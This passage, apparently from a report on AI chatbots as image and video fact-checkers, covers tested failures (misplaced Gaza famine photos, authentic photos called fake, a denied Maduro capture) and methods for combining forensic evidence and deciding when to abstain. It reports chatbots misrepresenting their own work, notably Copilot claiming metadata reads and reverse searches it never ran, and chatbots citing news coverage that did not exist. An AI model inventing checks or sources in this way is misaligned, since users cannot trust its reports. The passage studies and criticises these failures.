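The same chatbots had done worse a week and a half earlier. In *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem*, Novak (2026) tested them on a picture that was probably AI-generated and seemed to show Trump kissing an assistant on a golf course. Claude listed signs that the photo was real, including "anatomically consistent" hands and fingers, although the assistant's hand appears to have six fingers. ChatGPT and Copilot gave similar answers. Gemini said it found no SynthID watermark but that the picture might still be AI-generated, which is the right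 way to treat a missing watermark.

Novak did not call the picture a proven fake. A blurrier version was also circulating, and software could have added the finger while sharpening a real photo, though this was unlikely. But Claude's description of the hand was wrong whichever version came first, and it would have reassured a user about the detail that should have raised doubts.

People make these mistakes too. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, shared another fake picture connected with the dinner, called it "Photo of the year", and later deleted the post. *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (2026), published by the German broadcaster DW, reports that AI-generated pictures fooled several newsrooms, including DW's own. The newsrooms may have trusted the pictures because of the reputation of the agency that supplied them, much as Grok relied on the fact that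 the dinner took place.

### Real famine photos, wrong country

In summer 2025, Grok repeatedly told people that new photos of hungry children in Gaza were old photos from other countries.

| What the photo shows | Grok's answer |
|---|---|
| A girl begging for food, Gaza City, July 2025 | A Yazidi girl in Iraq, August 2014 |
| Yazan Abu Ful, aged two, Shati refugee camp, July 2025 | A hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, 2016 |
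| Mariam Dawwas, aged nine, Gaza City, August 2025 | Amal Hussain, aged seven, Yemen, October 2018 |

DW's *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025) reports that an ordinary reverse image search led to the Associated Press original of the first photo. The agency had also published a picture of the same girl from another angle. The error was therefore an easily avoidable failure of search.

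The errors hurt people who had told the truth. US Senator Bernie Sanders had posted the pictures of Yazan Abu Ful to rebut a claim that nobody was starving in Gaza. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) reports that people spread Grok's wrong answer about the pictures from X to Facebook and other sites. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that users accused a French lawmaker, Aymeric Caron, of disinformation for sharing the photo of Mariam Dawwas. After Grok wrongly said another photo from Gaza was taken elsewhere, users accused the newspaper Libération of manipulation for printing it.

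When users challenged Grok for placing the photo of Mariam Dawwas in Yemen, it said it based its answers on "verified sources". It eventually admitted the mistake but repeated it the next day. A correction in one conversation doesn't change the model, so the next user who asks may get the same error.

Nobody outside xAI knows exactly why Grok made these mistakes. Adam Berry, a data scientist whom Atkinson cites, pointed to Grok's published instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased. That might explain why it gave too little weight to a news agency's caption. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed the photo of Mariam Dawwas in Yemen. Mistral trains Le Chat partly on articles from AFP, the agency that took the photo.

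Both chatbots may have just matched an image of a starving child to famous pictures of an earlier famine, so a user who asked both might have wrongly taken their agreement as confirmation.

### Searching with a description instead of the picture

CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test that Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran in mid-2025. Researchers gave seven chatbots ten photos by professional photojournalists and asked whether each photo was real, and where, when and by whom it was taken. Only 14 of the 280 answers got the place, date and photographer all right. GPT-5, which the researchers added when it came out in August, did best, getting all three right in just over a quarter of its answers.

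The researchers thought a fact-checker could find this information fairly quickly with a reverse image search. Most of the chatbots instead described the image in words and searched for those words. One ChatGPT model said a photo of a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco came from wartime Ukraine. Its description was accurate but left out the details that made the photo unique, and a partly collapsed kitchen ceiling fits photos from either place.

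Chatbots also gave some clues too much weight. In a photo of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Grok identified a European number plate, southern European buildings and a shirt with the words "Venice Beach", and placed the floods in Venice, Italy. Perplexity, an AI search service, used the same kind of clues and got everything right, including the photographer, but it did so for only this one of the ten photos. Once a model had the wrong place, it usually got the date and photographer wrong too, because it based its later searches on that mistake.

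### Authentic photos called fake

All seven models also called at least one of the ten authentic photos AI-generated. The worst, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, mislabeled six. At that false-alarm rate, its "AI" verdict would have had a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.7, even if it caught every fake. Ten photos are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the result shows why a chatbot's "AI" verdict can be such weak evidence.

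GPT-5 called a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza AI-generated because a "thorough reverse search" hadn't found it in reputable outlets. That reasoning is sound only if the search would have found a published photo, and GPT-5's search was poor. Suppose that news outlets publish 90% of authentic photos this striking and that the chatbot's search finds a published photo 95% of the time. Finding no match would favour a fake by almost 7 to 1. If the search finds only a quarter of published photos, the ratio drops to about 1.3 to 1.

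When an AI wrongly labels a photo fake, people whom the mistake suits can spread it widely. In June 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California posted a photo of National Guard members sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles and blamed Trump. Some users put the photo into ChatGPT, which labeled it fake, and others then accused Newsom of sharing a fake image. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at Berkeley, later authenticated the photo with his team, and he describes the case in NPR's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025).

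In this case, and in those of Sanders, Caron and Libération, critics could cite a chatbot's apparently neutral answer against someone who had shared an authentic photo. This is a version of the liar's dividend that doesn't require anyone to lie, because the critics may have believed the answer.

### The capture that "didn't happen"

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. That morning, Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free, default versions because most people do, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. The Claude and Google chatbots answered correctly, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with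 breaking news*.

CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) explains the errors better than Wired, which attributed them to old training data that, for this version of ChatGPT, ended in September 2024. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the difference was probably whether the chatbot searched. Chatbots don't search for every question because searching is slow and expensive. An automatic system determines when to search, and on January 3 it presumably failed to trigger a search. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on the answer.

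Wired's question didn't include a picture, but the failure matters just as much when an analyst has one. AI-generated photos of Maduro under guard spread the same day. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* used a watermark detector to confirm that Google's tools had made some of them. A chatbot that denied the capture had happened would have rejected those pictures for the wrong reason, and would have rejected an authentic photo too. If it had relied only on the news, it might have accepted the fakes because they matched a real event. To avoid both mistakes, it would have needed to search the news and check the files separately.

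Perplexity correctly said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", but it also told the user that no credible reporting supported the premise. An analyst that hasn't searched today can't know that, and should say how recent its information is.

### Support that didn't exist

Some of the most misleading answers cited checks that were never run or sources that didn't exist. When the Tow Center gave Copilot a photo from an earthquake in Myanmar, it returned a complete forensic report. It claimed to have read the file's metadata, although the file was a screenshot and had none. It also claimed to have run three reverse image searches, used a Bellingcat tool that uses shadows to narrow down where a photo was taken, and searched copyright records. It concluded that John Smith had taken the photo at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

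If Copilot had really made those checks, their agreement would have been strong evidence, but it made none of them. Its report was therefore worse than a plain guess, because a reader would be more likely to believe it. The remedy is to check the record of the model's tool calls and give the answer no credit for a reverse image search that isn't there.

Chatbots also invented news coverage. One of the NewsGuard videos seemed to show an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old at the US–Mexico border. ChatGPT and Gemini both told the researchers that "news sources" confirmed the incident or were consistent with it. All three chatbots vouched for another video, in which an airline employee supposedly threw a passenger off a plane for wearing a Trump campaign hat. These answers are worse than misjudging the footage itself, because a user who doubts a video may not look for independent reports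 if the chatbot appears to have found them already.

Chatbots sometimes rely on forged sources. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta's chatbot attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that Le Point never ran the story. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. The chatbot warned that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end of its answer, after many readers would have stopped reading.

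### Different answers to the same question

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a bombed airport drew almost 7 million views on X. Hundreds of users asked Grok whether it was real. Researchers at the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, collected more than 300 of Grok's replies. In one, Grok said the video was "likely" to show real damage, and in another it said the video was "likely not authentic". According to Arab News, Grok sometimes reversed itself within a minute, and it placed the invented airport in Beirut, Gaza and Tehran in different replies.

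The language of the question can also change a chatbot's answer. Factnameh, in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, describes a war video that Grok called authentic footage of Iranian strikes on Israel when asked in English, but linked to Gaza when asked in Arabic. Both answers were wrong. The Tow Center found that chatbots sometimes called a downloaded photo AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photo real, or the reverse.

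Each user usually sees only one of these answers, and nothing in it shows that the next user may get the opposite. People on both sides of an argument can also keep asking until they get the answer they want, then post a screenshot of it.

The Atlantic Council's researchers found that Grok answered more consistently when it drew on Community Notes, although it still contradicted itself. This helps once volunteers have written a note, but the first people to ask about a new video won't have one.

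### Full Fact's trial and the companies' objections

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about claims it was about to debunk. Its reporters wrote a neutral question for each claim and put it to three Gemini models, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5 just before publishing an article. They asked again afterwards to find out whether the article had changed the answers. By the end of the first five months, Full Fact had listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and 6 from after. The 33 earlier entries, some of which cover several models, break down as follows:

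| What went wrong | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fabricated or edited media accepted as real | 14 |
| A photo or video given the wrong place, date or event | 10 |
| A video game or television drama taken for real war footage | 2 |
| Authentic footage called AI-generated | 1 |
| Errors about written claims and documents | 6 |

The fabricated items included a picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window and a view of Earth supposedly taken on NASA's Artemis II mission. The misplaced footage included a video of a fire in Glasgow that Grok and ChatGPT both said was in Tel Aviv. ChatGPT named a street there and an Israeli news outlet that had supposedly posted the video in October 2024.

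Only one entry is a false accusation of fakery, while every model in the Tow Center's test made at least one. Full Fact asked about claims it was going to debunk, so the models had few chances to reject a true claim with an authentic picture, and the low count doesn't show that chatbots had stopped making this mistake. Full Fact also doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate.

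Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel that most people don't use. This is partly fair, since two of the three Gemini models, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, belonged to an older generation. Full Fact's list names them in 11 and 10 of its 33 entries, but it also names the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7. Gemini 3.1 Pro called authentic footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and repeated the mistake after Full Fact had published a correction. Grok appears in 23 entries and ChatGPT in 9.

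Google added that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, the chatbot "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact got in touch, when at least some of the articles were already online. A chatbot can give the right answer by finding one of those articles, without being any better at judging the picture. The retest is therefore weak evidence of what users would have seen on the first day, though it is good evidence of what they would see later.

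OpenAI made a stronger objection, pointing out that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. A model that can't open the link has to guess from the wording of the question. This may explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro described a picture of a rally in Wigan as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT called it a car boot sale. If neither model saw the picture, these weren't errors in interpreting an image. But ordinary users also paste links, and a chatbot that can't open one should say so instead of describing a picture it hasn't seen.

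X didn't respond to Full Fact.

Full Fact's articles often helped. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself after the article appeared. But two Gemini models still called the Artemis II picture real, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. On another claim, Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

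### A test that chatbots mostly passed

The results were much better when NPR and NewsGuard tested written claims instead of files. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, one neutral and one worded as if the story were true. In July 2026, NewsGuard researchers put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Grok and Meta AI.

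On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

Ordinary search engines failed to challenge the false stories more often than the chatbots did. NPR counted a search as a failure when all the relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than either, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use.

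This result is consistent with the others because all 15 stories had already spread on websites and social media, and NewsGuard had written a report on each, so a chatbot with a good search tool could often find something useful. Morgan Wack, a researcher NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. That is the situation in the first hours after a fake appears, which is also when many people ask whether a picture is real. Claude's failures in the test fit this pattern, because it cited state-aligned sources more often in failed answers than in successful ones.

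Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, recommends asking a chatbot to take a second look at the evidence and sources after its first answer. This may well improve an answer about a written claim, because a second search can find a better source. A second look is less likely to correct an answer based on the picture alone. When Novak asked Grok more than once whether the dinner photo was real, its answers became more certain.

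### What newer models and tools changed

GPT-5's lead in the Tow Center's test seems to have come partly from searching with the image itself. It sometimes gave correct links to pages that contained the photo, which its predecessors didn't seem to do. But it didn't search this way consistently, and even the best model in the test failed to give a complete answer for almost three-quarters of the photos.

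By September 2026, ChatGPT and Gemini could reject the altered dinner photo, though only days before, ChatGPT had leaned towards accepting the golf-course picture. This shows that a chatbot that catches one fake may not catch another, but two pictures are too few to establish a trend.

Invisible watermarks have brought a clearer improvement. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* reports on a picture shared around the time of Iran's first match at the 2026 World Cup. A SynthID watermark showed that it was made with OpenAI's tools. Players really had held up school bags in March, in memory of people killed at a school in Iran, so a chatbot that judged only whether the scene was plausible could easily have accepted the picture as real.

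In October, Lead Stories used OpenAI's public checker on a supposed 1965 photo of Clint Eastwood, Sophia Loren and other film stars at a barbecue in Malibu. The checker found a SynthID mark there too. Lead Stories also traced the picture to a Facebook account that specialises in AI-generated nostalgic scenes of celebrities, which would have been good evidence even if somebody had removed the mark.

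## How should conflicting signals be combined, and when should the analyst withhold a verdict?

An analyst that runs a detector, looks for a watermark and searches for earlier copies often gets conflicting results. It can combine them into one answer by calculating a probability, following fixed rules, or giving everything to a model that acts as judge. An invented case shows how each method combines the same evidence.

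Suppose a video is captioned as showing a fire last night at a particular oil refinery. Based on similar videos it has checked, the analyst starts with a 40% probability that the caption is right, 35% that the video is authentic but out of context, showing a different fire, and 25% that AI generated it.

### Calculating a probability

To apply Bayes' rule to three explanations, the analyst multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the likelihood of each result, meaning how probable that result is if the explanation is true. It then divides each product by the sum of all three products, so that the final probabilities add up to 100%.

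The analyst finds no provenance signal, which is normal for authentic video and common for synthetic video. A detector labels the video "AI", as it does for 70% of synthetic videos and 10% of authentic ones. A search finds no earlier copy, which would be surprising if this were old footage. The chimneys and storage tanks match satellite pictures of the refinery. A forger might achieve that match by animating a real photo of the refinery, but footage of another refinery would rarely match.

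| Result | Likelihood if as captioned | If out of context | If synthetic | Probabilities so far, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 40%, 35%, 25% |
| No provenance signal | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 43%, 38%, 19% |
| Detector returns "AI" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 20%, 17.5%, 62.5% |
| No earlier copy found | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 23%, 6%, 71% |
| Landmarks match | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 46%, 1%, 54% |

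For "as captioned", the product is 0.40 × 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.0298. It is 0.0005 for "out of context" and 0.0349 for "synthetic". The sum is 0.0652, and 0.0298 is 46% of that. (The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

This evidence nearly rules out old footage but doesn't support a verdict on whether the video is real. An analyst that stopped before checking the landmarks would have reported a 71% chance that the video was synthetic.

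Now suppose the analyst finds that a satellite detected unusual heat at the refinery last night. The likelihoods are 0.70, 0.05 and 0.10, because clouds can hide a real fire and sensors sometimes pick up other heat. This single reading from outside the file outweighs the detector's flag and raises the probability that the video is as captioned to 86%, with 14% for synthetic and about 0.1% for out of context.

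### When the results aren't independent

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the results are independent within each explanation, which is often false. For example, it assumes that if the video is synthetic, knowing that the landmarks match doesn't change the chance that the detector flags it.

The easiest mistake is to count similar tools twice. Suppose that, before the satellite reading, a second detector with the same error rates also returns "AI". If the analyst treats the two results as independent, the probability that the video is synthetic rises from 54% to 89%. But if the detectors learned from the same data, they probably make the same mistakes. If the second repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms and 90% of its correct flags, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and the probability rises to 63%.

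Signals can also depend on each other within a single explanation. Suppose that a quarter of synthetic refinery videos are made by animating a real photo of the place. Their landmarks match 90% of the time, and the detector flags 40% of them. The rest are generated from text prompts, and their landmarks match 10% of the time, while the detector flags 80% of them. Across all the fakes, the averages are still 0.30 for landmarks and 0.7 for the detector, as in the table. But the detector now tends to miss the fakes with the right landmarks, so the chance that a fake shows both results is 0.15, not the 0.21 obtained by multiplying the averages. The probability of "as captioned" becomes 54% and "synthetic" falls to 45%, so the leading explanation changes even though every likelihood in the table was right.

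Omitting an explanation does similar damage. None of the three explanations covers an authentic video that someone sharpened with AI. If a fifth of people with real footage do this, and the detector flags 70% of sharpened videos, the chance of a flag on a correctly captioned video is 0.22 instead of 0.1, and the probability of "as captioned" rises from 46% to 65%.

The satellite reading needs the same scrutiny, because refineries burn off waste gas in flares. If flares alone set off the sensor on half of all nights, the likelihoods are more like 0.85, 0.5 and 0.5. The reading then raises the probability from 46% to only 59%. An analyst can check this by looking up how often the satellite detected heat there on earlier nights.

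### Following fixed rules

An analyst can avoid these estimates by using fixed rules. *MERIT* (Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that judges whether a headline and its picture are misinformation. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, runs three checks. The first looks for signs that AI made or altered the picture. The second rates the match between the picture and the headline as true, partial or false, with a confidence from 0 to 1. The third writes up to nine search queries over three rounds and summarises what it finds on the web about the headline.

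The same model then combines the checks by following written rules:

1. Answer "misinformation" if the search contradicts the headline, if the picture doesn't match it at all, or if the picture looks AI-generated with a confidence above 0.6.
2. If the picture matches only partly, look at the confidence. At 0.7 or above, assume that it shows the right subject with some details missing. Below 0.7, answer "misinformation", even if the headline is true and the picture genuine.
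3. Answer "not misinformation" only if the headline is accurate, the picture is authentic and the two belong together.

On 1,000 test items, 70% of them misinformation, the system caught 79% of the misinformation but also flagged 34% of the authentic news. A "misinformation" verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If 10% of the posts an analyst sees were misinformation, only one flag in five would be right.

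A system can get a high F1 score, which combines the share of misinformation caught with the share of flags that are right, while wrongly flagging most authentic news. The full system scored 81.65%. A version with only the final judge scored 82.74% by calling nearly everything misinformation, including 97% of the authentic news.

Removing one check at a time showed what each contributed:

| Removed | Fake or altered pictures caught | False headlines caught | Mismatched pictures caught | Authentic news passed |
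|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% | 84% | 70% | 66% |
| Picture inspection | 56% | 81% | 68% | 63% |
| Match between picture and headline | 96% | 82% | 56% | 62% |
| Web search | 92% | 69% | 67% | 76% |

Each check mostly catches a different kind of problem, which is a good reason to run all three. But when a single alarm is enough for a verdict, false alarms can accumulate. In MERIT, the web search seems to be the main source, since removing it cut the false alarm rate from 34% to 24%, while removing either of the other checks raised it slightly.

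The researchers also read through the errors and found that about 61% of the false alarms involved a weak match between picture and headline, because real news stories often use stock photos. The system flagged a true story about a beached whale because the photo showed a whale but not where it was. It flagged another about a college football game because there was little about that game online.

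Fixed rules make it easy to see which rule produced a verdict, but they discard most of the information about how strong the evidence is. A confidence of 0.59 that a picture is AI-generated has no effect on the verdict, while 0.61 decides it, just as 0.99 would. Given a detector score of 0.9, these rules would label the refinery video misinformation at step one, and the satellite reading couldn't change that. The rules also treat every AI-generated picture as misinformation, even one that openly illustrates a true story.

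### Letting a model judge

A judge can weigh things that a fixed rule ignores, such as whether a detector was suited to the picture at all. Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Agentic Forensics*, tested this with seven detectors. Two look for wholly generated images, two for altered faces and three for local edits. The system works in three stages:

1. All seven detectors run on the image. The three for local edits also return a heatmap of suspicious areas.
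2. A separate model call, the auditor, examines each detector's result. It reads a short card that explains what the detector is for, then keeps or discards the result.
3. The judge sees the image, the heatmaps and the remaining results with the auditors' comments. It inspects the image, lists the conflicts, considers which detectors may be wrong, and gives a verdict.

One example was an authentic photo of zebras. The two face detectors scored it 0.70 and 0.59, above their threshold of 0.5, although it contained no human face. The auditors discarded both scores. A detector for local edits returned the maximum score of 1.0, and its auditor kept that result. The judge, GPT-5, rejected it because the highlighted areas in the detector's heatmap followed the zebras' stripes, another detector's heatmap highlighted a different place, and both detectors for generated images had not flagged the photo.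 GPT-5 correctly judged the photo authentic.

The researchers compared versions of the system on 100 manipulated and 100 authentic images from collections that none of the detectors had been trained on. The likelihood ratios are calculated from their results.

| Version | Manipulated images caught | Authentic images passed | "Manipulated" favours manipulation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, any detector can raise the alarm | 100% | 7% | 1.1 |
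| One model audits and judges, Gemma 4 | 96% | 37% | 1.5 |
| Full system, GPT-4o | 99% | 28% | 1.4 |
| Full system, Gemma 4 | 95% | 47% | 1.8 |
| Full system, Gemma 4 auditors and GPT-5 judge | 86% | 82% | 4.8 |

Better judgement helped mainly by dismissing false alarms. Separate auditors added 10 points on authentic images, and replacing only the judge with GPT-5 added another 35. But a judge that is good at dismissing false alarms will sometimes dismiss a correct one, and the GPT-5 version missed 14 manipulated images, compared with 5 for Gemma 4.

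The version without a model isn't good evidence against arithmetic, because it didn't fairly test explicit probabilities. It called an image manipulated if any detector scored above 0.5, and averaged the scores only to choose the type of manipulation. If seven independent detectors each wrongly flagged 32% of authentic images, this rule would flag 93% of them. A proper calculation would give a face detector's score a likelihood ratio of 1 on a photo of zebras, because the score provides no evidence about whether such a picture was manipulated.

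The judge also sometimes reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The GPT-5 version caught 86 of the 100 manipulated images, but named a detector suited to the actual manipulation in only 72 of them. The system can't abstain, and it assumes that an image contains at most one kind of manipulation.

Researchers can also train a model to choose its tools. In *MM-VeriAgent*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small open model for reaching the right verdict, identifying the kind of deception and citing relevant evidence. The model learned which of nine tools to call and when to stop. On the benchmark that MERIT used, its accuracy at classifying items as authentic news or one of three kinds of deception rose from 34.3% to 70.4%.

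The researchers included a tool only if it outperformed GPT-5-mini working without tools or improved GPT-5-mini's answers. This screening was wise because one image detector was right only 31% of the time on a balanced test, while another reached 94%. But the training reward gave no credit for withholding a verdict, so it did not encourage the model to learn when to do so.

### What can mislead a judge

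A system that combines signals may give weight to evidence about a different question from the one it is meant to decide. In *Fact or Fake?* (2026), Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues tested a system that gathers evidence about a picture and its text, has two agents argue for and against the claim, and lets a neutral judge decide. It reached an F1 of about 0.81 on one dataset and 0.55 on another. When the researchers added deepfake detectors' results to the evidence, F1 fell by 0.04 to 0.08. One likely reason is that a detector passes an authentic photo even when its caption is false, while a fact-check should fail the pair.

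Inspecting the file can still help, since MERIT caught far fewer fake pictures without it. The detectors in Sagar and colleagues' test were poor on these collections even when used alone, and a judge that knew their error rates might have done better. But the result is a good reason to judge the file evidence separately before letting it influence the verdict on the claim.

Forgers can also write evidence for the judge to read. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports that seven language models, including GPT-5, were good at recognising false claims until they saw deceptive evidence. In the hardest setting, with refined evidence, their accuracy fell by between 43.8% and 82.5% in relative terms. A 50% fall would take a model from 90% accuracy to 45%. Reading three persuasive invented articles about the refinery fire may make a judge less reliable than reading nothing.

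Even accurate tools can distort an analyst's reading of an image. In November 2026, Li and colleagues, whose detector separates camera noise from scene content, reported that numerical scores strongly anchor multimodal models. When the scores were misleading, a model could give too little weight to the visual evidence. Presenting the scores as context instead of as a verdict reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

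In tests with 400 pairs of pictures, each an original and a processed or edited version, four models first described what had changed. They then received two similarity scores and a heatmap, and could revise their answers. GPT-4o-mini revised 76% of its answers and GPT-4o revised 15%. On average, the extra information helped, and all four models became 5 to 8 points better at naming the type of change.

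In one failure, somebody had changed only a photo's focal length, and the model correctly reported that no object had changed. After a check flagged that this report conflicted with the heatmap, the model claimed that a white object had disappeared. The researchers didn't measure how often such anchoring happens. But their procedure already had the model look at the photo before it saw any scores, so looking first evidently doesn't always prevent anchoring.

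Anchoring also makes the model's report depend on the detector. If a detector's score changes what the model reports seeing, the report partly repeats the score, and an analyst that counts both counts some of the detector's evidence twice. It is safer to save the description the model gives before it sees any scores, and use only that as visual evidence.

These weaknesses suggest dividing the work between a model and ordinary code. The model seems best suited to deciding whether a tool applies to the picture, which explanations are missing and which results share a cause. Code can then multiply the likelihoods, since a striking number won't bias the calculation. This design is reasonable, but none of these studies tested it.

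### How sure is sure enough?

A probability doesn't say what to do. That also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the refinery video is as captioned, *F* the cost of accepting it if it isn't, and *T* the cost of rejecting it if it is. The average costs are:

cost of accepting = (1 − *p*) × *F*

cost of rejecting = *p* × *T*

Accepting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *F* is less than *p* × *T*. Rearranged, this gives the threshold:

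accept if *p* > *F* / (*F* + *T*)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for accepting a video is 50%. If accepting a fake is nine times as bad as rejecting a true video, it is 90%. If accepting a fake has a weight of 5 and rejecting a true video has a weight of 4, it is 5/9, or about 56%. With that last threshold, an analyst forced to choose would reject the refinery video, even though it has a 46% chance of being what its caption says.

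How confident someone should be that a video is real before acting on it depends on the decision they face. A news editor may want to be 90% sure before publishing a video of smoke from a refinery. Someone who lives beside the refinery only has to decide whether to close the windows. If breathing the smoke would be 20 times as bad as closing them needlessly, they should close them once the probability that the video is real exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. An analyst that tells both of them only "unverified" doesn't help the resident much, because the probability could still be well above 5%.

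### When to withhold a verdict

Abstention is a third option with its own cost, *W*, such as a delay or a user who goes elsewhere for an answer. Accepting is better than withholding only if (1 − *p*) × *F* is below *W*, and rejecting is better only if *p* × *T* is below *W*. So the analyst should:

- accept if *p* is above 1 − *W*/*F*
- reject if *p* is below *W*/*T*
- withhold a verdict in between.

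With *F* at 5, *T* at 4 and *W* at 1, the analyst should accept above 80%, reject below 25% and withhold a verdict in between. At 46%, the expected loss is 2.7 from accepting the refinery video, 1.8 from rejecting it and 1 from withholding, so the analyst should withhold. If the loss from withholding were more than about 2.2, the analyst should always accept or reject. That may be the case in an emergency, when waiting does as much harm as a mistake.

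Before withholding a verdict, the analyst should look for a check that could settle the matter. The satellite reading is a good one because either result would allow a decision. Heat would raise the probability to 86%, so the analyst could accept the caption, while no heat would lower it to 22%, so the analyst could reject it. Running a third detector that resembles the first two would probably leave the analyst undecided.

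An analyst that abstains more often makes fewer mistakes but has lower coverage, which is the share of items on which it gives a verdict. Suppose a well-calibrated analyst examines 1,000 videos. It is 98% sure of its best answer on 300, 90% sure on another 300, 75% sure on 200 and 55% sure on the last 200.

| Minimum probability for a verdict | Coverage | Wrong verdicts | Error rate among verdicts |
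|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 176 | 17.6% |
| 70% | 80% | 86 | 10.8% |
| 85% | 60% | 36 | 6% |
| 95% | 30% | 6 | 2% |

The right row depends on how the verdicts will be used. A tool that sorts posts for human checkers might reasonably use 70%, while one whose verdicts go straight to the public might need 95%. Withholding verdicts also lowers the error rate only if the analyst's confidence tends to be higher when it is right. For many of the models that judged portraits, it was hardly any higher. If a model like that withholds its least confident answers, it covers fewer cases and still gets nearly the same share of them wrong.

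An analyst can also abstain just to avoid blame for a wrong verdict, and a politician who wants people to doubt an authentic recording can then quote "inconclusive". *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), tells US intelligence analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. An AI analyst should therefore withhold only the part of its verdict that the evidence doesn't settle. At 46%, it can't say whether the refinery video is synthetic, but it can say that the video almost certainly isn't old footage of another fire.

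The analyst should also say why it is withholding a verdict. A user who learns that five checks gave conflicting results knows to wait for new evidence, while one who learns that the analyst couldn't open the video knows to upload it again. Chatbots rarely give even the basic warning that they can't reliably detect AI-generated video.

### How to word the answer

A useful answer treats the file, the caption and the claim separately, because the probabilities can differ a lot. In the refinery case, suppose that one in ten fakes of this kind depicts a fire that really happened. Together with the likelihoods above, that gives these figures:

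| Question | Before the satellite reading | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI generate the file? | 54% | 14% |
| Does the video show what the caption says? | 46% | 86% |
| Was there a fire at the refinery last night? | 51% | 96% |

After the reading, the analyst can be more confident that the fire happened than that the video is authentic, since even a fake may depict a real event. A single label such as "86% authentic" would leave out this difference.

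The ODNI standards, first set in 2007 and approved again in June 2023 according to *IC Analytic Standards*, offer a vocabulary for such figures. An analyst may use one of two sets of terms. This is the more familiar one:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
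| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The standards separate likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, such as the refinery having burned. Confidence reflects the amount and quality of the evidence behind that judgement. A report must not state both in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Anyone can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The analyst's 46% for the refinery video is a similar likelihood, but it warrants less confidence because it rests on conflicting results and could change within the hour.

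Likelihood and confidence are still connected. The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, calls it nonsensical to report with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another. Poor evidence has likelihood ratios close to 1, so it shouldn't move anyone to near certainty. If an AI analyst writes "almost certainly synthetic" and then "low confidence", it has probably trusted a detector too much.

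ODNI also asks analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations and name the developments that would change their judgement. Before the satellite reading, an answer about the refinery video might say:

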